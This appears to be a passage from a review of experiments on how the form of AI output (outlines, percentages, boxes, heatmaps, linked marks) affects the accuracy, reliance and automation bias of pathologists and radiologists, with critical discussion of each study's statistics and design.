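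Even so, there are good reasons why AI might save more time here than in grading a tumour with xPath. One definite metastasis is enough to answer the main question, and the pathologists said they stopped checking the smaller outlines once they had found an obvious metastasis. Most false outlines surrounded harmless structures that they recognised easily, such as blood vessels and nerves. Their department had also worked entirely on screen since 2015, so they didn't have to learn a new way of reading slides during the trial.

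They must have checked the outlines very quickly. The AI drew an average of 10.5 false outlines per slide, 7.1 of them yellow. At that rate, a specimen with 11.7 slides would have about 123 false outlines. Checking them all in 3 minutes 41 seconds would allow 1.8 seconds for each, even if they looked at nothing else.

### An outlined metastasis that the pathologist missed

Pathologists using the AI missed two micrometastases. One was in tissue that heat had damaged during surgery, and neither the AI nor the pathologist could have recognised it on that slide. The AI had outlined part of the other micrometastasis in yellow and orange, but the pathologist overlooked it. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues assume that the pathologist did not check these outlines because those colours meant a lower probability.

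The table suggests that this was not the only case. The AI alone outlined 18 of the 25 metastases, while pathologists using it reported 15, so they failed to report at least three that it had marked. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's performance, because a researcher who knew where the metastases were judged its results afterwards and counted an outline of any colour. A yellow outline among ten others on the slide is much weaker evidence for a pathologist who doesn't know the answer.

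Colour helps the pathologist decide which outlines to look at first. It may also encourage them to skip the rest, and the smallest metastases are probably the most likely to get a low probability. The researchers conclude that pathologists have to review every outline, including the yellow ones, and they criticise the viewer because moving from one outline to the next takes time when there are many.

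They propose showing the outlined areas as three galleries of small images, one for each colour, inside the hospital's normal viewer. Their department had already built such a display for its own mitosis AI. A gallery would let the pathologist compare dozens of areas without moving across the slide, but the small images would cut off the surrounding tissue. The trial did not test this display, so the time it would save is unknown.

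### Estimating the share of tumour cells

Before a laboratory tests a tumour for mutations, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If the true share is too low, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Pathologists usually estimate by eye, and their answers vary widely.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) studied how an AI figure affects these estimates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) further analysed data from the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The 28 participants included 25 pathologists, and more than half of the participants had over 15 years' experience.

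They estimated the percentage in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a working system that the researchers had trained to detect cells. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

On average, the participants' estimates were closer to the reference with AI. Without the countdown, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. The difference was statistically significant across the whole experiment. But everyone worked without AI first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

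The average error matters less than whether an estimate falls on the correct side of the threshold for testing. The researchers used 25%, the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), a participant who had been on the correct side without AI moved to the wrong side, in agreement with an incorrect AI figure. In another 29, the participant moved from the wrong side to the correct one. Following the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, even though it reduced the average error.

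The 7% is a share of all the estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant had been wrong from the start. The rate must be higher among estimates where the participant had been right and the AI was wrong. But some of the 38 changes might have happened without AI. It is unclear how many, because no group in the experiment made both estimates unaided.

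### The pull of the AI's number

People often stay too close to the first number they see, even when they have reason to doubt it. Psychologists call this anchoring. To measure it, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts each participant's estimate with AI from two numbers, the participant's earlier estimate alone and the AI's figure:

estimate with AI ≈ 0.55 × estimate alone + 0.44 × AI figure

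Suppose a participant estimated 20% alone and the AI estimates 40%. The model's terms for these two estimates add up to 11 + 17.6, or about 29%, which takes the estimate from below the 25% threshold to above it. The full model also has a constant and an adjustment for each participant, which this sum leaves out.

Giving the AI's figure almost as much weight as one's own is not necessarily a mistake, because the average of two estimates that are about equally good and have different errors is usually better than either one. But people also need to be able to give less weight to a bad figure, and participants did so to some extent. They gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the reference than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away.

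However, the weight of 0.44 probably overstates the anchoring. Suppose an image contains 40% tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 40%, and a participant who first estimated 30% gives 38% two weeks later. The AI's figure may have influenced the second estimate, or the participant may have judged the image better the second time. Either way, the model counts the change as the AI's influence. The weight of 0.30 is better evidence of anchoring, because in the cases it covers, a more accurate second estimate would not usually have been closer to the AI's.

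Participants who had more experience, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues found that when a participant's first estimate and the AI's were wrong in a similar way, the participant stayed closer to the AI's figure and became more confident. This kind of error is especially hard to catch because there is no disagreement to prompt a second look.

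### Ten seconds per image

The table compares the estimates made with and without the countdown. Errors are average distances from the reference in percentage points.

| Measure | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Error alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct estimates overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Error in the overturned estimates | 19.4 | 27.8 |
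| Weight of participant's own estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of AI figure | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The countdown made participants less accurate when they worked alone, but made little difference when they had the AI. They also relied on the AI more under the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying its figure), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Relying on the AI is a reasonable way to cope with a lack of time, and it worked on average because the AI was often right.

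The countdown did not make participants overturn more correct estimates, but Rosbach and colleagues report that the resulting errors were larger, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. They conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. The evidence is weak because each average comes from only 19 estimates, which varied widely. If those estimates are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from errors about 4 points smaller with the countdown to 21 points larger.

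A countdown for each image also differs from the time pressure pathologists usually face. They normally have a set of cases to finish by the end of the day, so they can hurry through the easy ones and spend longer on the hard ones. The countdown prevented this. It also left little time to check the AI's figure, as a careful pathologist might do in a clinic when a result is near the threshold.

### A mark or a number

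These studies suggest that the form of an AI result affects how experts use it. Pathologists can accept or reject each marked cell or outlined area separately. But if they suspect that a percentage is wrong, they have no obvious way to correct it and may settle for a figure between the AI's and their own. That would explain the anchoring that Rosbach and colleagues measured.

None of the studies tests this explanation directly, and they differ in the task, the AI and the readers as well as in the form of the result. In the percentage experiment, the screen also showed which cells the AI had detected and example images to explain its reasoning. All participants saw this same display when they had the AI, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of the percentage. The researchers suggest that the example images may have increased participants' trust in the AI and so their reliance on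 it.

Showing the cells the AI detected could in principle make its percentage easier to check. If the AI has labelled 40 of 100 cells as tumour cells, and the pathologist sees that 10 of those 40 are inflammatory cells, the correct figure is 30%. But the pathologist has to notice the errors, count them and work out the new percentage, which is hard to do in ten seconds. A viewer could recalculate the figure whenever the pathologist relabels a cell or a group of cells, much as xPath updates the suggested grade when a pathologist rejects a mitosis the AI has marked.

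A direct test could use the same cell detector to show one group of pathologists only the percentage, another only the marked cells, and a third both, with the same AI errors in each version. A fourth group would estimate twice without AI, to show how often people change their minds anyway. If the percentage causes the anchoring, the group that sees only marked cells should change fewer correct estimates than the groups that see the percentage. If the marks mainly make the AI look more trustworthy, the group that sees both could do worse than the group that sees only the percentage.

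## Text, scores, boxes and explanations on chest radiographs

Researchers have compared different ways of displaying the same AI findings on chest radiographs. In these images, the ribs, blood vessels and heart overlap the lungs and can hide a nodule, a small round shadow that may be an early cancer. A radiologist who suspects a nodule usually asks for a CT scan, which shows the chest in slices.

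An AI system can report a nodule in words, add a confidence score, or mark its location on the radiograph. A mark saves the radiologist from searching for the finding, but it may also make a false finding more convincing. In an experiment in Melbourne, radiologists did no better with a location mark than without AI, but two American experiments found that boxes helped.

### Words alone, or with a score and an overlay

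Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces*, tested three ways of displaying AI output at the Royal Melbourne Hospital. Ten radiologists, two of them trainees, judged 140 chest radiographs. Tissue samples had confirmed a nodule in 81 patients, and CT had shown that the other 59 were normal. The radiologists worked without AI or with one of the three displays, with a four-week washout between sessions. The AI was a commercial product from Annalise.ai that can report 124 findings.

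| Display | AUC | P value against no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | |
| Text only | 0.87 | below 0.001 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Text, confidence score and image overlay | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Only the text display brought a significant improvement, and the P values show how uncertain the other two results are. Compared with 0.82, the AUC was 0.87 with text only and 0.77 with text and a score. The second difference has a P value of 0.46, which puts it about 0.74 standard errors from zero. Its standard error is therefore about 0.07, whereas the one for text only must be below about 0.015. The radiologists may have reacted to the score in very different ways, which would make its average effect harder to estimate.

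These standard errors give a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 0.18 to a gain of about 0.08 for text with a score, and from a loss of about 0.11 to a gain of about 0.07 for the full display. Both intervals include losses as well as the 0.05 gain that radiologists achieved with text alone, so the fuller displays may have done harm or helped just as much as text alone. The P values compare each display with no AI, so they do not show that text alone is better than text with a score and an overlay.

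The experiment is also weak evidence against overlays, because the overlay never appeared without a score. The AUC fell by 0.10 when the researchers added the score to the text, and rose by 0.03 when they added the overlay as well. If either change is real, the score is more likely than the overlay to have caused the poor results.

A confidence score could mislead a radiologist in either direction. If the AI reports a real nodule with 55% confidence, an unsure radiologist may dismiss it because the number is low. A high number could make a false nodule more convincing. *Artificial Intelligence user interface preferences in radiology* (Gill, Rainey and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a Canadian study of another chest radiograph tool did not know what the confidence levels referred to. But if real nodules tend to get higher scores than false ones, the scores could help radiologists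 rank doubtful films more accurately.

The Melbourne system showed the score and overlay only when the AI reported a positive finding. On all other films, the three displays were identical, so the score and overlay could have affected those readings only indirectly, for example by changing how much the radiologists trusted the AI.

### Twenty-five seconds per film

The Melbourne radiologists had 25 seconds for each film. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may have kept the radiologists from making full use of the more complex displays. A radiologist can read a short text quickly and spend the rest of the time on the film. With the full display, the radiologist also has to interpret the score and compare the overlay with the anatomy beneath it.

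Other studies suggest that this takes a substantial share of the 25 seconds. Gill and colleagues report that heatmaps increased reporting time by 33% in the Canadian study. In one of the American experiments, physicians working at their own pace spent about 20 seconds on the AI's advice alone, after they had looked at the film. The time limit therefore probably put the full display at the greatest disadvantage. It also prevented the researchers from finding out whether any display saved time.

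With only ten readers, two or three who react badly to a display can noticeably lower the average. Health Imaging's *'Too many cooks in the kitchen'* reports on a study of 140 radiologists who read chest radiographs with and without AI. AI's effect on performance varied between radiologists and was hard to predict. Another ten radiologists in Melbourne might therefore have produced a different ranking of the displays.

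### The display that most radiologists preferred

Eight of the ten radiologists in Melbourne preferred the full display, although only the text display significantly improved their performance. Jennifer Tang, who led the study, warns in a statement from the Royal Melbourne Hospital against designing interfaces based only on users' preferences.

The radiologists had good reason to want the overlay. If the AI reports a nodule only in text and they cannot find it, they have to decide whether to trust the report anyway. An overlay marks the location, so they can judge the shadow for themselves. This makes the work more comfortable, but it does not guarantee a better judgement. The pathologists who tested xPath and NaviPath also preferred the AI tool, even though they took longer with it on average.

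Gill and colleagues searched the literature from 2013 to 2023 for studies of radiology staff's preferences for AI displays. They found only six, none with more than 17 participants. Users tended to prefer heatmaps and detailed displays, but they also asked for simple designs that would not interfere with their work. In the interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists also warned against crowding the screen with information. People may want each extra detail on its own but still find the combined display too busy.

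Radiologists' preferences after a short test may also change with use. After a few hundred overlays, they may learn where the AI tends to go wrong, or they may stop looking at the overlays. The Melbourne experiment was too short to show either effect.

Gill and colleagues describe the Melbourne study as funded by an AI vendor, but Tang and colleagues declared no funding. The discrepancy matters less here than in a comparison of AI with no AI, because a vendor would gain little from a finding that its fuller displays brought no improvement.

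### Wrong results on twelve films

The AUCs from Melbourne combine films where the AI was right with films where it was wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* by making up the AI results. Six radiologists at Brown University read the same 90 films in each of four sessions, held at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer. For each film, the radiologists decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

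One of the researchers had chosen all the AI results, though the radiologists thought they were testing several real AI programs. The simulated AI called 4 of the 45 cancers normal and 8 of the 45 healthy patients abnormal, giving a sensitivity of 91%, a specificity of 82% and an AUC of 0.87. The researchers told the radiologists only that each program's AUC was above 0.85, which was true and close to the performance of real systems. They excluded one radiologist who had realized the programs were not real, so the results come from five readers.

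In the first session, the radiologists worked without AI. In the other three, the AI's result, "Normal" or "Abnormal", appeared in a corner of the film, and the experimenter read it aloud. The researchers told the radiologists that the AI results would be deleted for one of these sessions and saved for the other two. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious area on every film that the AI labeled abnormal.

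The table shows the error rates on the 12 films where the AI was wrong, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | Cancers missed (4 films) | Unnecessary CT scans (8 films) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% (0.4 to 16.0) | 51.4% (19.4 to 82.3) |
| AI saved, no box | 33.0% (21.5 to 46.9) | 86.0% (67.5 to 94.8) |
| AI deleted, no box | 26.7% (17.7 to 38.1) | 80.5% (59.0 to 92.2) |
| AI saved, box | 20.7% (9.4 to 39.6) | 80.5% (52.7 to 93.8) |

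Without AI, the radiologists almost never missed the four cancers. When the AI called the same films normal, they missed them between a fifth and a third of the time. The rate of unnecessary CT scans also rose, although it was already high without AI. The radiologists knew that the researchers had added diseased cases to the set, and they believed that all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75. Both would have made them more suspicious of a doubtful shadow. On the 78 films where the AI was right, the radiologists were more accurate with it than without it.

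Bernstein and colleagues suspect that wrong AI results do more harm in the clinic than in their experiment. They had to choose films that radiologists usually read correctly, and they think readers are harder to mislead on such films. They also point out that their readers were probably less tired than during a clinical shift. But the experiment could also have exaggerated the effect, because no patient would suffer if a reader wrongly followed the AI, and because someone was reading the AI's answers aloud. The effect in a clinic could therefore be larger or smaller.

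### Fewer missed cancers on films without a box

When the AI results were saved, radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers with boxes and 33.0% without them (p = 0.04). The AI had called all four of these films normal, so none of them had a box in any session. If the boxes helped radiologists avoid the AI's mistakes, they must have done so through the other films.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort. A radiologist who doesn't have to search for the AI's finding on one film may have more attention left for the next, and so may find a cancer that the AI missed. This is plausible, but they did not measure effort or report reading times.

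The boxes may also have made the radiologists more sceptical. A box on harmless tissue shows them that the AI has made a mistake, whereas the word "Abnormal" doesn't show them what the AI flagged. After seeing several such boxes, they might be more willing to overrule the AI when it labels a film normal. A questionnaire about trust during the session could have tested this explanation.

Practice is a third possible explanation, since the session with boxes always came last. By then, the radiologists had seen the 90 films three times, twice with the same wrong AI results. The average gap between sessions was almost four months, so they probably remembered few of the films, but they may have become better at the task or more suspicious of AI in general. The researchers put the boxes last because a box reveals a location that radiologists might remember in a later session. They could have avoided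 confusing the effect of practice with that of the boxes by recruiting more radiologists and never showing boxes to half of them.

The sample is also very small. Five radiologists reading four films make 20 readings per session, so 33.0% corresponds to about seven missed cancers and 20.7% to about four. The percentages come from a statistical model, so the actual counts may differ somewhat. If three readings changed, all from wrong to right, chance alone would make all three change in the same direction a quarter of the time. The reported p value of 0.04 therefore depends heavily on the model. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 200 readings with each display, if the readings were independent.

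There is better evidence that boxes help when the AI is right. The AI correctly reported 41 cancers, and the radiologists recommended a CT scan for significantly more of these when they saw a box (p < 0.001). Here the box could help directly by showing them the cancer. This comparison includes about ten times as many films as the one for missed cancers, but practice could have affected it too. On films with a false-positive AI result, the box made no significant difference (80.5% against 86.0%, p = 0.19).

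### Saved and deleted AI results

The radiologists ordered unnecessary CT scans for 86.0% of the false-positive films when they thought the hospital would save the AI results, and for 80.5% when they thought it would delete them (p = 0.03). Neither session included boxes. The order of the two sessions varied among the radiologists, so practice is a less likely explanation here.

Bernstein and colleagues suspect that the radiologists were thinking of liability. If a radiologist dismisses a shadow that the AI flagged, a saved result is a record of the disagreement, and a lawyer could ask to see it if the patient turns out to have cancer. Ordering a CT scan is safer for the radiologist, even if the patient probably doesn't need one.

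With 40 readings in each session, the difference is about two readings. The radiologists also missed fewer cancers when they thought the results would be deleted (26.7% against 33.0%), but this difference was not significant (p = 0.13). The two differences are similar in percentage points, so the experiment does not show that saving results affects one kind of error more than the other.

The effect could be stronger in a clinic, because the radiologists knew that they were taking part in research and could not be sued. An AI with this one's specificity would wrongly flag 178 of every 1,000 healthy patients. If the 5.5-point difference held in a clinic, deleting the AI's results would avoid about 10 unnecessary CT scans among those patients (5.5% of 178).

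But deleting the results would make mistakes harder to investigate. A hospital could not check later how often the AI had been wrong, or how often a radiologist had wrongly overruled it. For pathology, Lu and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent record of each AI conclusion and what the reviewer did with it. A hospital could keep the results outside the patient's file and use them for quality control. Whether that would reassure radiologists probably depends on whether a court could still demand the results.

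### A box or an example image

AI can explain its advice by showing what it found on a radiograph or by comparing the radiograph with others. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2024 study that tested both. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and other institutions recruited 220 physicians: 132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three quarters of the physicians were residents.

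Each physician diagnosed eight patients online, using a chest film and a short clinical history for each. The physician first examined the film without AI advice, then saw a simulated AI's advice and could accept, change or reject it. The advice was wrong for two of the eight films, chosen at random for each physician.

One group of physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the film that had supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis, such as a cloudy area in the lung for pneumonia. The other group saw a global explanation, a typical film of the same diagnosis from another patient, shown beside the first with a note that the AI had found the two similar.

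| AI advice | Correct diagnoses with box | Correct diagnoses with example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was correct, the physicians were right more often with a box than with an example image. The difference of 7.5 percentage points was statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval would be about 4 to 11 points if the readings were independent. The difference was largest for a broken rib, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly with a box and 46% with an example image. A box should help most with findings like this, which are easy to overlook but often recognisable once the physician looks at the right spot. There was almost no difference for one of the two collapsed lungs, which about 97% of physicians recognised with either explanation.

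When the advice was incorrect, physicians in both groups were wrong about three quarters of the time. They were slightly less accurate with a box, though not significantly so. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 percentage points worse to 6 better, so the boxes could have made physicians considerably easier to mislead.

Whether the advice was correct affected diagnoses far more than the type of explanation did. On one film, which showed fluid in the lungs, 94% of the physicians who received correct advice made the right diagnosis, compared with 19% of those who received the AI's incorrect suggestion of pneumonia. Because the researchers assigned the wrong advice at random, the advice almost certainly caused most of this difference.

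But the study had no group without AI, so it does not show how many of the errors the physicians would have made on their own. It also had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so although boxes were better than example images when the advice was correct, the example images might have been no better than plain text, or worse.

The advice also came with a confidence level between 65% and 94%. When the advice was correct, a box helped radiologists more than an example image did only if the confidence level was low. For the other physicians, the box had this advantage only if the level was high. The researchers suggest that radiologists were especially sceptical of an example image shown with low confidence, while the other physicians found a box shown with high confidence especially convincing.

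This pattern comes from a comparison of several subgroups, so it needs confirmation. The researchers also drew more precise boxes and chose clearer examples when the confidence score was high, so the physicians may have reacted to the quality of the explanation and paid little attention to the score.

### Agreeing faster

Physicians who saw a box spent, on average, just under four seconds less on the AI's advice than those who saw an example image. With correct advice, the averages were 19.0 and 22.7 seconds, and with incorrect advice they were 19.6 and 23.5 seconds. Both groups averaged less than a second longer on incorrect advice.

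The researchers also measured "simple trust", which is how closely the physician's diagnosis matched the AI's, divided by the number of seconds the physician spent on the advice. A physician who fully agreed after 10 seconds would score 10% per second, and one who fully agreed after 20 seconds would score 5%. Physicians who saw boxes scored higher, whether the AI was right or wrong. In the RSNA article, Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, warns that physicians may rely too much on AI that points to a specific area.

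However, the measure does not show how carefully the physicians checked the advice. An example image gives them a second film to look at, which takes time even if they check nothing. A box shows them where to look, so they can check the finding faster. When the advice was wrong, the two groups diagnosed about the same share of cases correctly, so the difference in simple trust may come mostly from the time they took. Recording eye movements would show whether physicians with a box looked at less of the film.

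*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, includes seven studies of medical imaging, and in four of them explanations increased clinicians' trust. But trust is a poor measure of success, because more trust helps only if clinicians trust the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong.

Boxes also help users catch some kinds of mistakes more than others. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* looked at AI that determines a cancer's stage, or how far it has spread. Explanations of individual tumour sites helped users spot local errors, such as harmless tissue that the AI had mistaken for cancer, but did not show how the AI used those sites to determine the overall stage. On a chest radiograph, a box lets the physician check whether there is a cloudy area, but it does not show why the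 AI labelled that area pneumonia rather than fluid.

### Why the location marks had different effects

The table compares the three experiments. In the last row, "better" and "no clear change" refer to the comparison in the row above it.

| | Melbourne | Brown | Johns Hopkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 10 radiologists | 5 radiologists | 132 radiologists, 88 other physicians |
| Films per reader | 140 | 90 | 8 |
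| Task | Detect nodules | Decide on a CT scan | Name the diagnosis |
| AI | Commercial product | Simulated | Simulated |
| Location mark | Overlay, always with a score | Box | Box |
| Compared with | No AI | Same result without a box | Example image |
| Readers with location mark | No clear change | Better when AI was right | Better when AI was right |

The Melbourne and Brown results appear to conflict mainly because the researchers compared different things. The published P value from Melbourne compares text, a score and an overlay together with no AI. At Brown, the radiologists saw the same AI result with and without a box. The closest comparison in Melbourne is between text with a score and the full display. AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.80 when the overlay was added, which is also a gain but far too uncertain to confirm the Brown result.

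The quality of the marks probably mattered too. At Johns Hopkins, three radiologists prepared the boxes, so those for correct advice were well placed. The Melbourne overlay came from a working AI system, which may correctly classify a film as abnormal but highlight the wrong area. In the Canadian study that Gill and colleagues reviewed, participants made contradictory comments about the heatmap's accuracy. A badly placed overlay could lead a radiologist to reject a correct result. The two experiments with simulated AI therefore show the effect of well-placed boxes, and a real system may help less.

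Experience is another possible reason. Eight of the ten Melbourne radiologists had finished their training, while most of the Johns Hopkins participants were residents and many were not radiologists. Someone who rarely reads chest radiographs has more to gain from a mark that shows where to look. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) supports this explanation. Physicians saw correct advice with or without location marks on the film, a more direct test than comparing boxes with example images. The physicians who benefited were those who did not specialise in reading such films. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment does not show whether the marks would also have made wrong advice more convincing.

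The tasks also differed. The Melbourne radiologists knew they were looking for nodules, so the text already identified what to search for. At Johns Hopkins, the answer could be anything from a dislocated joint to a hernia, and a box narrowed down both the location and the likely diagnosis. Only the Melbourne radiologists had a 25-second limit.

How far readers follow a mark may also depend on how good they think the AI is. RSNA describes an experiment in which 30 readers judged 120 chest radiographs, half of them with lung cancer, first alone and then with one of two versions of an AI system. Readers were more willing to change their answers with the more accurate version, which RSNA attributes to trust. A display that works well with a reliable AI might therefore have less effect with a weak one, because readers would pay less attention to its results, whether correct or incorrect.

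### A heatmap and a percentage from a weak AI

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested similar displays with a weak AI. The 94 participants were radiography students and radiographers, who take X-rays and in Britain often interpret them too. Participants looked for abnormalities on radiographs of arms and hands. After giving their own answer, they saw a heatmap, then the AI's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage. They could change their answer after each.

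The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the experiment. Since 12 of the 21 were normal, a program that labeled every examination normal would have been right just as often. The feedback still improved accuracy when the AI was right, except among students judging abnormal examinations. It did not help when the AI was wrong, and participants trusted the AI less at the end than at the start.

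In these results, as in the chest experiments, the benefit depended on whether the AI was right. They are weaker evidence about which display is better, because participants always saw the heatmap before the diagnosis. Those who had already changed their answer because of the heatmap had less reason to change it again when they saw the percentage. Each participant also judged only three examinations, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the heatmap.

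## AI marks in breast screening: linked navigation and the number of marks

A box on a chest radiograph can show the radiologist exactly where to look because the image is flat. In breast tomosynthesis, which some screening programmes use, the radiologist also needs to know how deep to look. The X-ray tube moves over the breast in an arc, taking a series of exposures that a computer turns into a stack of images, each showing a thin layer of tissue.

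An ordinary mammogram projects the whole breast onto one image, where normal tissue can hide a cancer or look like one. In a stack of layered images, a lump is sharp in the few layers that pass through it and blurred in the rest. But the radiologist has far more images to examine, because layers are usually about 1 mm apart. A breast compressed to 59 mm produces about 60 layers, and a full examination, with two views of each breast, produces about 240. Reading them takes significantly longer than reading ordinary mammograms.

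AI can search every layer, but if its marks appear only inside the stack, the radiologist still has to scroll to the right depth to see them. Some viewers therefore also show the marks on a synthetic mammogram, a single flat image computed from the stack. When the radiologist clicks a mark there, the viewer opens the layer where the AI found the suspicious area.

### Clicking a mark to open its layer

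In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* (2021), van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues had 18 American radiologists read 240 tomosynthesis examinations with and without AI, in random order and at least four weeks apart. Sixty-five of the women had cancer, and the researchers had favoured hard-to-see cancers when selecting the examinations. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and each marked area from 1 to 100.

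Nine of the radiologists had the synthetic mammogram and could click on its marks. The other nine saw the marks only in the stack.

| | Linked marks | Marks in the stack only |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time without AI | 39 s | 42 s |
| Reading time with AI | 32 s | 40 s |
| Reduction in time (95% CI) | 19% (16 to 22) | 4% (1 to 7) |
| Radiologists faster with AI | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| AUC without AI | 0.820 | 0.846 |
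| AUC with AI | 0.861 | 0.866 |
| Gain in AUC (95% CI) | 0.041 (0.019 to 0.063) | 0.020 (−0.004 to 0.044) |

The researchers designed the study to compare reading with and without AI. Across all 18 radiologists, AI cut the average reading time from 41 to 36 seconds and raised the AUC from 0.833 to 0.863, both statistically significant changes. The comparison between the two groups comes closer to testing the interface, but the researchers describe that difference without testing it statistically.

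The groups also consisted of different people, and individual radiologists varied much more than the narrow confidence intervals for reading time suggest. In the group with linked marks, one radiologist's reading time fell from 45 seconds to 26 with AI, while another's rose from 24 to 28. The published times for each radiologist give an average saving of 8.0 seconds with linked marks and 1.4 seconds without them. If each radiologist counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the 6.6-second difference runs from about 14 seconds in favour of the linked marks to 1 second against them.

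The evidence that linked marks improve accuracy is even weaker. The intervals for the two gains in AUC overlap, and the groups scored almost the same with AI (0.861 and 0.866). The group with linked marks gained more mainly because it had started lower, so it may have had more room to improve.

Even if the difference in reading time is real, the link may not be the cause. The radiologists who could click on marks also had the synthetic mammogram, a flat image that gives an overview of the breast, as the large overview in the Leeds viewer does for a slide. The paper describes this image as part of the sessions with AI. If these radiologists didn't have it in the other sessions, it could account for some of the time they saved.

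The AI's score for the whole examination probably saved time too. In the group with linked marks, reading time fell most, by about 30%, on examinations with the lowest scores, where there was probably little to click on. On one healthy woman's examination with a score of 1, 17 of the 18 radiologists were faster with AI, and the average time fell from 36 to 19 seconds. At least eight of those 17 were using the version without linked marks.

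van Winkel and colleagues acknowledge that reading times depend heavily on the viewer. In an earlier study of another AI by Conant and colleagues, radiologists took almost twice as long without AI, but with AI they also needed about 30 seconds. As in the SmartScope test, a slow viewer may simply have left more room for improvement. Some of the researchers in the 2021 study worked for ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI they tested.

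Clicking instead of scrolling through dozens of layers should save some time. A study could measure how much by having the same radiologists read in two sessions, both with the AI marks and the synthetic mammogram, but with the link switched on in only one.

### Cancers that the AI leaves unmarked

Faster navigation to a mark does not help readers find a cancer that the AI has not marked. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with Lunit's commercial AI. The full study appeared in *Radiology* on 14 July 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

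The researchers chose many cases where the AI was wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 healthy women's mammograms. Readers decided whether to recall each woman for further tests.

On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, a drop from ten cancers found to between five and six. On the 14 mammograms with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so readers recalled fewer of these healthy women when they used the AI.

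Bernstein and colleagues had found the opposite on chest radiographs, where false-positive AI results led to more unnecessary CT scans. Their AI labelled a film only as "Abnormal", whereas Lunit's software gives each mark a score from 0 to 100. A low score may reassure the reader. AuntMinnie shows a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it as suspicious when they read it without AI, but only two did with AI. Some readers may also have stopped suspecting a spot when the AI had not marked it.

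The order of the sessions could also explain the results. All the readers worked without AI first, and they may have become less willing to recall women by the second session. That change alone would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here. A group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown how large this effect was.

Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib's explanation that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. But over 25 seconds the difference is less than one fixation, which seems unlikely to explain why the median reader missed four or five more cancers.

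Taib and colleagues report that fixations were also slightly shorter on mammograms with false marks, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. Taib interprets this as a quicker, more superficial review of the false marks, but AuntMinnie attributes the change to the missed cancers instead. Hall lists the readers' inexperience with AI among the study's limitations, along with the use of a single product and the small number of healthy cases without marks.

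An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had a more favourable result. Its 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and their AUC was higher with AI. They looked more at the suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, which helps only if the cancer is in a marked area. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* reports no evidence of a difference in reading time.

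In ordinary screening, an AI should miss a smaller share of cancers than the 35% in the British test set. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises MASAI, a randomised Swedish screening trial in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. A screening programme can therefore find more cancers overall even if its readers become worse at finding the ones the AI misses.

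### Early mammography software

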